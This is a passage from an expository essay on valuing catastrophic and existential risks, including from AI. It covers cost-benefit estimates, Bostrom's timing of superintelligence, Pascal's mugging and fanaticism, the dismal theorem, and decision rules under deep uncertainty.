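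Strangely, the reduction made killing a quarter of humanity five times worse than killing everyone in Posner's estimates. An asteroid impact that would kill 1.5 billion people was likely enough that he did not apply the reduction, and he valued that loss at $3 quadrillion. When Johnson used $5 million per life instead, the loss of 6 billion people came to $30 quadrillion, before any allowance for future generations.

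Even with the lower value, Posner concluded that Brookhaven's collider wasn't worth running. He estimated its net benefit at $400 million. Assuming a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster a year, he put the cost of the danger at $500 million. Parson replaced that probability with the CERN physicists' limit of 1 in 500 million, which reduced the cost to $10 million, so Posner's verdict depended on which very small probability he chose.

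Shulman and Thornley avoid some of these problems by counting only American lives and using cautious figures. They propose a ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion, mostly for defences against pandemics but also for work on nuclear weapons and AI. They think it would lower the chance of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting future benefits by 7% a year.

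The programme passes the test, but the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is a guess. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like this one, and they find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious figures, the programme would fail the test if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

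In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) considers AI alone. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of people. In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with other assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs and was zero in a third of them.

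Spending 15.8% of GDP does not pass the simple test. GDP is about $85,000 per person a year, so the spending would cost each person about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over ten years. In the example, those ten years of spending would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. In this March 2025 draft, Jones seems to count the safety from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. A rougher calculation in the same paper is sounder. Removing a 1% risk completely is worth $100,000 per person, so spending 5% of GDP for 20 years, or $85,000 per person, would be worthwhile if it removed the risk.

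The larger disagreement is about how much spending on safety would reduce the risk. On Jones's assumptions, the first $400 billion would cut it by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to achieve a reduction 20 times as large, though they spread it over three dangers. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume that spending could remove the danger altogether. They find that this would be worth at least 10% of consumption every year, even at AI experts' lowest estimates of the risk. None of these estimates is based on measurements of how much AI safety spending reduces the risk.

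### How bad is the worst outcome?

A count of deaths leaves out some of the worst outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence over the future. People could lose that influence without anyone dying, and could even remain prosperous. A severity rating therefore has to include what later generations would lose if humanity could never recover.

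The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how much those later generations matter. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. But the 80 million survivors of the first war could rebuild, and the Earth will remain habitable for a very long time. If 100 million people would otherwise be born every year for the next million years, the second war would prevent 100 trillion births, or 12,500 for each person alive today.

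Other philosophers deny that this is a loss. They hold that only people who will exist whatever we do count, since someone who never exists isn't deprived of anything. On this view, the second war is worse than the first by 80 million deaths, about a hundredth of the difference between the first war and peace. The view explains why few people think couples have a duty to have happy children. It has more trouble explaining why it would be wrong to create a child who would live only in agony, since that child's existence also depends on what we do. Someone who accepts the view can still regret extinction for other reasons, such as the end of everything earlier generations worked to build.

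Counting future lives greatly changes the cost-benefit calculation. With 100 trillion future lives valued at $10 million each, reducing the risk by 1 in a billion would justify spending $1 trillion. If only people alive today count, the reduction would have to be 1 in 80,000. Shulman and Thornley say that the argument from future lives "overshoots", and they prefer to justify public spending by the interests of people alive today. A government that followed the argument might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. That is a good reason for a democracy not to base its spending on the value of future lives, but it doesn't show that future people are worth less.

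A scale that puts extinction at the top can also make other disasters look small. In 2002, Bostrom wrote that even the worst wars and plagues are "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls this callous and says that researchers of existential risk have ignored a huge body of work on genocide. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's language and reading. But counting future generations makes extinction worse without making genocide less bad, and a government can work to prevent both.

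### If the danger never goes away

Even someone who counts every future generation may gain less from preventing extinction than Parfit's comparison suggests. Thorstad, who also criticised the argument for an intelligence explosion, showed this with a simple model. Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value *v*, and that every century brings the same risk of extinction *r*. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − *r*)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − *r*)³, and so on. The expected value of the whole future is:

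(1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + (1 − *r*)³*v* + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

Now suppose that people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth this century's value plus the value of everything after it:

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* = *v* ÷ *r*

The gain is the extra chance of survival multiplied by what survival is worth:

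(*f* × *r*) × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

The risk *r* cancels out. When the risk is high, removing a tenth of it saves more percentage points, but the survivors can expect a shorter future because they face the same high risk in every later century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century, and removing all of it is worth one century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%.

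A tenth of a century of human life is still an enormous benefit that could justify a great deal of spending, but it is far less than a share of 100 trillion lives. People who think extinction is very likely in every century therefore have less reason to appeal to a vast future.

The usual reply is that the risk will fall. Jones mentions the idea that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to be in great danger but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000*v*, whereas it would be worth 5*v* if the risk stayed at 20%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by two percentage points:

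0.02 × 1,000*v* = 20*v*

That is 200 times the 0.1*v* in Thorstad's model. But the gain is that large only if the risk falls a long way and stays low. If it fell only to 5% per century, the gain would be 0.4*v*.

A singularity might bring such a fall. If people kept control of superintelligent machines, the machines could help prevent wars and stop new diseases, but they could also help people invent weapons faster than anyone could find defences. Later centuries may also be worth more than this one if more people live in them or people live better, which would raise the gain even if the risk stayed the same. Anyone who bases a policy on an immense future should give reasons for these assumptions, because the conclusion depends on them. Thorstad's result makes little difference to Shulman and Thornley's calculation, because about 80% of the years of life their programme would save belong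 to people already alive.

### What delay costs

Stopping a technology can also lead to deaths that the technology would have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

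In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. He supposes that superintelligence would provide medicine good enough to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the machine immediately kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%

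An average can hide what most people would care about. Life expectancy rises from 40 years to 56 even with a 96% chance that everyone dies at once. The result also depends on the assumed 1,400 years of life, which is far beyond anything medicine has achieved. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Besides building the machine now or never, engineers could delay it and use the time to make it safer. Bostrom's next model weighs that benefit against the people who die while waiting. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and each year of safety work removes a tenth of what remains. Waiting one year removes two percentage points of risk. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. Those people lose an 80% chance of a very long life. Across the whole population, that is also a loss of about two points, so there is little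 reason to wait. But if the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year removes five points of risk, and the loss from deaths is only 1.25 points.

The death rate in this model is too high for short delays. An annual rate of one in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but most people alive today will die decades from now. The 62 million who die each year are less than 0.8% of the population. The table applies Bostrom's formula to both his rate and a rate of 1%, which allows for people growing older during the delay. In every row, safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

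| Risk at the start | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 1% die each year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | none | 2 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 17 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 22 years |

A more realistic death rate therefore greatly strengthens the case for waiting, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. But waiting is justified only if safety work reduces the risk fast enough. At a starting risk of 20%, neither death rate would justify any delay if that work removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year.

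Bostrom expects the fastest progress to come just after engineers have built the machine and before it is widely used, because they could then test the machine itself. He suggests moving quickly to that point and pausing there for months or a few years. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to military laboratories or less careful countries, chips might pile up and make the next advance more sudden, and a temporary ban might become permanent. Because he doesn't estimate how likely any of these are, the list doesn't rule out a pause, but it is a reason to design one carefully.

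The argument for hurrying depends more on medical advances than on wealth. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises an earlier model by Jones, in which explosive growth justifies a risk of extinction only if people expect to live much longer or if extra wealth remains unusually valuable to people who are already rich. Most people who could already buy almost anything would not risk their lives to become richer.

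The people who decide may also have different interests from everyone else. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and found that selfish decision-makers should accept an even higher risk. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, who can wait longer.

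In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's paper on other grounds. He argues that hardly anyone would accept a large chance of being killed in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people. One version of Bostrom's model partly answers the point about preferences. It assumes that people value extra years less as their lives get longer, and it recommends somewhat longer waits. But no change to the model answers the point about consent. People who would die during a delay haven't consented to it either, though failing to rescue someone is usually a lesser wrong than exposing them to a new danger.

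Häggström also objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Bostrom wrote in the LessWrong discussion of his paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people. Suppose superintelligence would save everyone who would otherwise die, starting on its first day. 62 million people would then die during a year's delay. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points. If 100 trillion future people count as well, a reduction of about 1 in 1.6 million is enough.

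## Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Multiplying probability by severity is a sensible way to judge the risks of house fires and shuttle flights, but it can lead to very strange conclusions when the stakes are large enough. Some philosophers think there could be 10⁵⁰ future people. If so, delaying superintelligence by a year would be worth 62 million deaths even if the delay cut the chance of extinction by only 1 in 10⁴², a reduction nobody could ever detect. Decision theorists call it fanaticism to accept such reasoning without limit, so that any probability of a good or bad outcome, however tiny, can outweigh a certainty if the outcome is large enough.

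### Pascal's mugging

The best-known objection to fanaticism is Bostrom's story *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises him ten times its value the next day. Pascal refuses, but admits there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep his promise. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the wallet's value. Pascal still refuses, because the wallet holds 10 livres and he doubts that the mugger has 20,000.

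The mugger now claims to have magic powers and offers extra days of happy life instead of money. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them as promised at 1 in 10 quadrillion . The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal's expected gain is:

(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days

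Pascal can find no mistake in the sum and hands over his wallet.

He could have refused by believing the mugger less as the promise grew, as he did with the money. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), the post that named the problem, explains why this is hard to keep up. A common rule for judging unfamiliar claims gives a lower probability to those that take longer to describe, but some gigantic numbers have short descriptions. Suppose a listener's credence falls a thousandfold with every character the mugger adds to the promise. Changing 10^10 to 10^10^10 adds three characters, so the credence falls to a billionth of what it was. The reward grows from a 1 followed by ten zeros to a 1 followed by ten billion zeros.

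In Yudkowsky's version, the mugger demands five dollars and threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people. In this mathematical shorthand, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. The fourth arrow makes the number far larger still. Even if the probability that the mugger is telling the truth had as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters, multiplying it by the number of people threatened would still give an enormous number of expected deaths.

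One reader objected that paying might be just as likely to kill those people as refusing. Ord and colleagues used a similar argument about dropping pencils. The objection works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal, because with so many lives at stake even the slightest difference decides the matter. People keep their word a little more often than chance would suggest, so the probabilities are not equal. Yudkowsky had no solution, but wrote that he would rather doubt his grasp of rationality than pay. He worried that a machine built to strictly multiply probabilities by stakes would pay.

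### How to keep the wallet

The simplest defence is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Monton (2019) argues for this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, on the grounds that anyone who always maximises expected utility may end up poor and close to death for no good reason. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Monton sets his own threshold at 1 in 2 quadrillion but thinks it can reasonably vary from person to person. Pascal's probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion is below that threshold, so he would keep his wallet, but at 1 in 1 quadrillion he would lose it.

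Whether a possibility falls below the threshold also depends on how finely people divide up what might happen. The chance that a house will burn down this year is far above 1 in 2 quadrillion, but the chance that the fire will start in any particular billionth of a second is far below it. Someone who ignored each of those possibilities separately would never buy insurance. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a fix that ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. But then creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one with a probability just above it. Philosophers call ignoring small probabilities "Nicolausian discounting", and Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that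 any precise version of it either becomes fanatical again or produces circular preferences.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues for a threshold on the better ground that evidence is often too coarse to support very small probabilities. Nobody can say whether a mugger's chance of having magic powers is 1 in 10¹⁶ or 1 in 10³⁰. That is a good reason to ignore the figure when nothing else supports the claim, but a poor reason to round down a physicist's estimate of a collider disaster, because a mistake in the calculation could mean that the true chance is much higher.

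Someone could instead hold that there is a limit to how much any outcome can matter. If no reward were worth more to Pascal than a million happy days, the mugger's best offer would be worth a ten-billionth of a day. But then huge differences close to the limit hardly count. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that leads to a long happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10 billion happy years are close to the limit, a person should refuse to extend them to 10⁸⁰ if doing so would add one second of misery on tails. A limit is even harder to accept for suffering, since the billionth year of torment is presumably as bad as the first.

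If the limit covers everything good that ever happens, the value of helping people today also depends on how much good has happened in other times and places. For example, a doctor would need to know how happy people were in ancient Egypt to judge how much a new vaccine matters.

The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Yudkowsky, suggested a more principled version of Pascal's first instinct, which was to believe the mugger less as the promise grew. Only a tiny fraction of people can each control the fate of a vast number of others. If a claim implies that the listener is the one person in *N* with such power, the listener's credence should start at about 1 in *N*. The expected number of lives at stake is then about one, however large *N* becomes. But, as Yudkowsky pointed out, a listener who followed this rule would have to keep disbelieving the mugger even after seeing what looked like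 overwhelming proof.

The rule is much less severe for claims about the singularity. If 100 trillion people could live after us, people alive today make up about 1 in 12,500 of the total. The credence that our generation will decide the fate of all the rest would start at about 1 in 12,500. Ordinary evidence can overcome odds like that, just as checking a winning lottery ticket overcomes much longer ones. With 10⁵⁰ future people, the starting credence would be about 1 in 10⁴⁰, which would cancel most of the extra value the larger population was supposed to add.

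### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that choosing between fanaticism and these defences is hard, even though giving Pascal's wallet to the mugger looks foolish. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with a probability of only 99.9%. He then keeps offering further trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

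| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts all 50,000 gives up a guaranteed year of life for practically nothing and will almost certainly die that night.

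Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of valuing such tickets has at least one of three unwelcome features. People who accept every trade are reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical. People who stop at some point are timid, because they refuse a slightly lower probability however much the devil adds to the reward. The only other option is to prefer each new ticket to the one before and still prefer the first ticket to the last. The devil could charge people with such preferences a small fee for every exchange and lead them round in a circle until their money ran out.

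The defences against the mugger work badly here. With a limit of a million happy days, or about 2,700 years, a person would accept four trades and then refuse the fifth even if it offered a trillion times as many years. With Monton's threshold, a person would accept about 35,200 trades before stopping. The ticket would by then have a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of working, so the cautious person would be almost as certain to die that night as the reckless one. Believing less as the stakes rise protects people only from promises they are free to doubt, so it doesn't help here, where the odds are fixed in the story.

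*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) concludes from problems like these that fanaticism is highly plausible compared with the alternatives. But fanaticism has its own problem with the St Petersburg game, which was invented in the 18th century. A player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A fanatic would therefore rather play than receive any prize the game offers. Even after winning a billion units, the fanatic would be disappointed and would trade them for another turn.

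Fanatics also have trouble with infinite rewards. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation that could build a utopia but gives a tiny probability to research discovering a source of infinite value. Fanatics would put nearly everything into the research and keep going after centuries of failure, because they could never be completely certain it was hopeless.

It is also not enough to reject fanaticism as probably wrong. Some philosophers think that people who are unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories by how likely they think each one is, as they would weigh ordinary possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on standard assumptions, anyone who does this and gives fanaticism any chance of being true must behave like a fanatic. They treat this as a problem for weighing theories this way, and a person can avoid it by acting on the theory they find most likely.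 In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney recommends a middle position on which a person may reasonably choose either the certain reward or the long shot, because neither has to be better.

Every option has absurd implications, so an absurd implication isn't enough to refute one of them, though it does show where to be careful. When the probability is a few per cent and the loss is one people can comprehend, the rival views usually give similar advice, so people can decide what to do before philosophers have chosen between them.

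### The dismal theorem

Economists ran into a related problem when they tried to put a price on climate change. In 2009, Martin Weitzman of Harvard University published what he called the dismal theorem. According to the theorem, the expected loss from a danger has no upper limit under certain conditions, so a cost-benefit analysis would justify paying any price to reduce it.

Suppose a disaster could halve what people have to live on once, twice, three times or more, and each further halving makes the outcome twice as bad. If each outcome is four times as rare as the one before, it adds only half as much to the expected loss, and the total approaches a finite limit. If each is only 1.5 times as rare, it adds a third more than the one before (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33), and the total grows without limit. Statisticians say the second kind of danger has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are not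 much rarer than bad ones.

Ignorance alone can make a tail fat. People with a thousand years of flood records can be fairly sure how high a river will rise, but with only five years of records they can't rule out a flood far worse than any they have seen. Weitzman thought this was also true of a planet with more carbon dioxide in its air than people had ever experienced, and it is at least as true of machines nobody has built.

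William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as people approach losing everything. A society that cared that much would give up almost all it had to escape even the tiniest chance of ruin. People don't behave like this, since they accept a small risk of death whenever they drive to work. Nordhaus also thought extreme outcomes were most worrying when society could not learn about the danger and change course in time.

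A limit on the harm makes the expected loss finite again, but the loss may depend heavily on where the limit is. In the fat-tailed example, counting 20 halvings instead of 10 makes the expected loss about 19 times as large.

Nordhaus's reply refutes the idea that a possible AI catastrophe justifies unlimited spending, because the death of everyone alive would be an enormous but finite loss of 8 billion lives. His point about learning is less reassuring for AI. The climate changes over decades, and governments can cut emissions further if the news is bad. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first failure with a superintelligence would be the last, nobody could learn from it and respond.

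### Does a 1% credence settle the matter?

Fat tails make the worst outcomes dominate a calculation. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell has argued that the theory with the highest stakes can dominate in the same way, even if it is probably false. He was answering Thorstad, who had shown that preventing extinction is worth far less if the risk stays high in every later century, and had called the arguments for an eventual fall in risk inconclusive. Yetter-Chappell replied that this was not enough. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a theory on which a project is worth 1 and 1% credence in a theory on which it is worth 1,000,000:

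0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,001

Almost all the value comes from the theory the person thinks is wrong. To show that the stakes are low, a critic has to show that the high-stakes theory is vanishingly unlikely.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that the 1% must be supported by evidence. Anyone can invent a theory with enormous stakes, such as Thorstad's "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give this a probability below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Countless detailed stories about the distant future contradict one another, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so most of them must be extremely improbable.

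The idea that humanity is in a "time of perils" is less silly than the carols. But Thorstad points out that its most ambitious versions require the risk of extinction to be something like 10% to 20% this century, fall to a ten-thousandth of that or less within a few centuries, and then stay there without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. He doesn't think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 1 in 100,000. The figure matters a great deal to the value of the project, which would be about 2 if the credence in the second theory above were one in a million, and barely more than 1 if it were one in a billion.

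Thorstad adds that people who defend a project this way tend to do so repeatedly. They might claim a 1% chance that the risk will fall, then a 1% chance that the future population will be immense, then a 1% chance that fanaticism is correct. If a project's value depends on eight such claims all being true, and each has a 1% chance given that the earlier ones are true, the combined probability is 1 in 10 quadrillion. This is the same probability Pascal gave the mugger, and it is below Monton's threshold.

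In the comments under Thorstad's post, Yetter-Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. His main point was about how expected value works, and the 1% was an illustration for readers who already found it reasonable. He said the paper he had criticised argued only that the case for a fall in risk was inconclusive, not that the chance of one was negligible. He also thought the carols were far less credible than the time of perils.

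Yetter-Chappell is right that "probably false" is a good reason to stop believing a theory but not to leave it out of the calculation. Thorstad is right that 1% is a substantial credence, and that calling a theory "credible" doesn't justify giving it that much. They still disagree about how probable a lasting fall in risk is, and settling that requires evidence about the world. One reason to expect such a fall is that people in every generation want to avoid extinction and will try to, whereas nobody is working towards the carols. But no safeguard has ever lasted a million years.

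The less ambitious versions are easier to believe, and they don't dominate in the same way. Suppose a project would remove a tenth of a 20% risk this century. On Thorstad's model this is worth a tenth of a century of human life if the risk never changes, and 20 centuries if it falls to 0.1%. Someone with 1% credence in the fall should value the project at:

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 20 ≈ 0.3 centuries

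Taking the possibility seriously triples the value of the project. Multiplying it by thousands would require the risk to fall much further and stay low for much longer, which is less likely.

### Is the singularity a mugging?

Critics sometimes call any argument about human extinction a Pascal's mugging. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, this misuses the term, which applies only when the stakes are very high and the probability is very small. A 1% or 5% chance of catastrophe is far higher than Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion. Homeowners insure against fires that have much less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and we don't consider them fanatics. Even a sceptic's one-in-a-million estimate for an AI catastrophe is 2 billion times Monton's threshold. These estimates may be badly wrong, but showing that requires arguments about AI, which the comparison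 to Pascal's mugging doesn't provide.

The comparison is stronger when it concerns one person's chance of making a difference. Suppose 10,000 researchers could together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Each would lower it by an average of 1 in a million, a probability that the mathematician Émile Borel thought people could ignore. If all of them took Borel's advice, nobody would do the work. Similarly, if one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, the expected benefit of voting is $3,000.

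According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen rejects the claims that extinction risks are small enough to ignore and that each person's chance of preventing extinction is too small to matter. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, compare efforts to prevent extinction with wearing a seat belt. A 500-mile drive carries about a 1 in a million risk of death, and it isn't fanatical to guard against that.

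*Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt is reasonable but denies that this justifies great sacrifices for one-in-a-million chances. A single 10-mile trip carries a risk of about 1 in 50 million. Over 50,000 such trips, the risk is about 1 in 1,000, and a driver can reduce it with a habit that takes two seconds per trip. Someone who gives up a career or a fortune for one small chance has no such series to average over. But a government that funds thousands of researchers is in much the same position as the lifelong driver, because it can judge the programme as a whole.

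Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If smaller sums help in proportion, a gift of $100 has a 1 in a trillion chance of doing so, and a gift of five cents has a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance, which is exactly Monton's threshold. It would be odd to ignore the chance that a four-cent gift helps but give full weight to the chance that a six-cent gift does, so it makes more sense to apply a threshold to the whole spending programme than to each gift.

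If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, the $1 billion would save 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. That is very cheap by the standards of American safety rules, even counting only people alive today. The weak point is the figure of 1 in 100,000, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the true figure were 1 in 100 million, each life would cost $12.5 million and the programme would narrowly fail the usual test.

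The mugging remains a serious objection when an argument works only because it counts an immense number of future people. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces the mugger's magic powers with ordinary facts. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint, and the argument for buying it is that any action has some tiny chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. If there could be 10⁵⁰ future people, a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving them would be worth 10 billion lives in expectation. But nobody has any idea whether buying the pint makes extinction more or less likely.

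Some arguments for AI proposals have the same defect. A campaigner may admit that a law would barely reduce the risk, but insist that the future is so large that even a tiny reduction justifies the law. If the law might also raise the risk by pushing research into secret laboratories, the size of the future magnifies that harm just as much. The number of future people can't show whether the law would raise or lower the risk.

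## Choosing a response when the probabilities cannot be trusted

People who will never agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe still have to live under the same AI laws. They face deep uncertainty, meaning they can't agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains why being unable to list the possible events is a harder problem than being unable to assign them probabilities. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the events but don't know their probabilities. In 2020, John Kay and Mervyn King described "radical uncertainty", in which nobody can think of all the events. Regulators who assess a new drug know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it, whereas regulators of advanced AI don't know everything they should be looking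 for.

### Four rules for one decision

Suppose a government facing a possible danger from AI is choosing between doing nothing, paying for research and monitoring, and pausing development. The numbers below are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars.

| Option | Loss if the danger is unreal | Loss if the danger is real | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 850 |
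| Research and monitoring | 5 | 400 | 250 |
| Pause | 100 | 150 | 100 |

A government that wants to minimise its worst loss should pause, because it can then lose at most 150. Decision theorists call this rule maximin.

Regret is the difference between what the government loses and the least it could have lost if it had known the truth. If the danger is real, the least possible loss is 150, so choosing research gives a regret of 400 − 150 = 250. If the danger is unreal, the least possible loss is 0, so pausing gives a regret of 100. Minimising the largest regret therefore also means choosing the pause.

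Minimising expected loss requires a probability, *p*, that the danger is real:

do nothing: 1,000*p*

research: 5(1 − *p*) + 400*p* = 5 + 395*p*

pause: 100(1 − *p*) + 150*p* = 100 + 50*p*

Doing nothing is best if *p* is below about 0.8% (5 ÷ 605). Research is best from there up to about 27.5% (95 ÷ 345), and the pause is best above that.

The fourth rule is for people who can agree on a credible range of probabilities but not on a single figure. They keep only the options that have the smallest expected loss at some probability in the range. If the range is 1% to 20%, they keep only research. If it is 0.1% to 20%, they also keep doing nothing, and if it is 0.1% to 50%, they keep the pause as well.

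### What the rules assume

A government that minimises its worst loss ignores probabilities, so it would pause even if the danger had a one in a trillion chance of being real. It would also accept almost any extra loss in the harmless case for a slightly better worst case. If the pause lost 399 whether or not the danger was real, the government would still prefer it to research, giving up 394 in the harmless case to save 1 in the dangerous one.

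The trouble with minimising regret is that the answer can depend on options nobody wants. For example, a government might also have the option of rushing ahead, which gains 200 if the danger is unreal and loses 2,000 if it is real. If the government paused and the danger was unreal, its regret would now be 300, because it would regret missing that gain as well as the cost of the pause. The largest regret for research is still 250, so research becomes the best choice. The option of rushing ahead changes the answer even though the government would never choose it, since its largest regret is 1,850.

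Minimising expected loss requires a usable probability, but it can be rough because the government only needs to know whether it is below 0.8%, between 0.8% and 27.5%, or above 27.5%. People who say 1% and 25% disagree by a factor of 25 but should still choose the same policy. Choosing research when doing nothing would be better also adds little expected loss. At 0.38%, research has an expected loss only 2.7 units greater than doing nothing, while at 10%, doing nothing has an expected loss 55.5 units greater than research.

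The credible-range rule requires less, but it may not settle on one option. It can also reject a good compromise. Suppose a partial pause would lose 45 units if the danger is not real and 295 if it is. No probability makes it the best option, so the rule rejects it. But if the credible range is 10% to 40%, the expected loss from a partial pause is never more than about 26 units above that of the best option. The gap can reach 43 units for research and about 60 for a full pause.

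None of the rules can correct a bad table, so Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to add the disasters it leaves out, based on an exercise for insurers. In 2024, the US terrorism insurance programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, the hour, the wind and the weight of the explosive. Nobody has carried out such an attack, but insurers can estimate the losses because they know what they cover in the area.

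For AI, one team would write similarly detailed scenarios, including what might have prevented the disaster. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each scenario was and how much damage it would do. Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to work independently. One good reason is that people who have spent a month inventing a story are poor judges of whether it will come true. Writers who had to defend a probability might also leave out the strangest scenarios, which may be the ones nobody has prepared for.

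The proposal is more likely to improve the list of scenarios than the estimates of their probabilities. An underwriter can look up property values in Atlanta but has no comparable records for a superintelligence. Jackson and colleagues found that scenarios of AI catastrophe have become more sophisticated, but that few methods exist for assigning them probabilities or using them to compare policies.

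### Better safe than sorry

The precautionary principle, the best-known advice for acting without reliable probabilities, has weak and strong forms. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) quotes a weak form from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. Few people would disagree, but a government still has to work out which measures are cost-effective.

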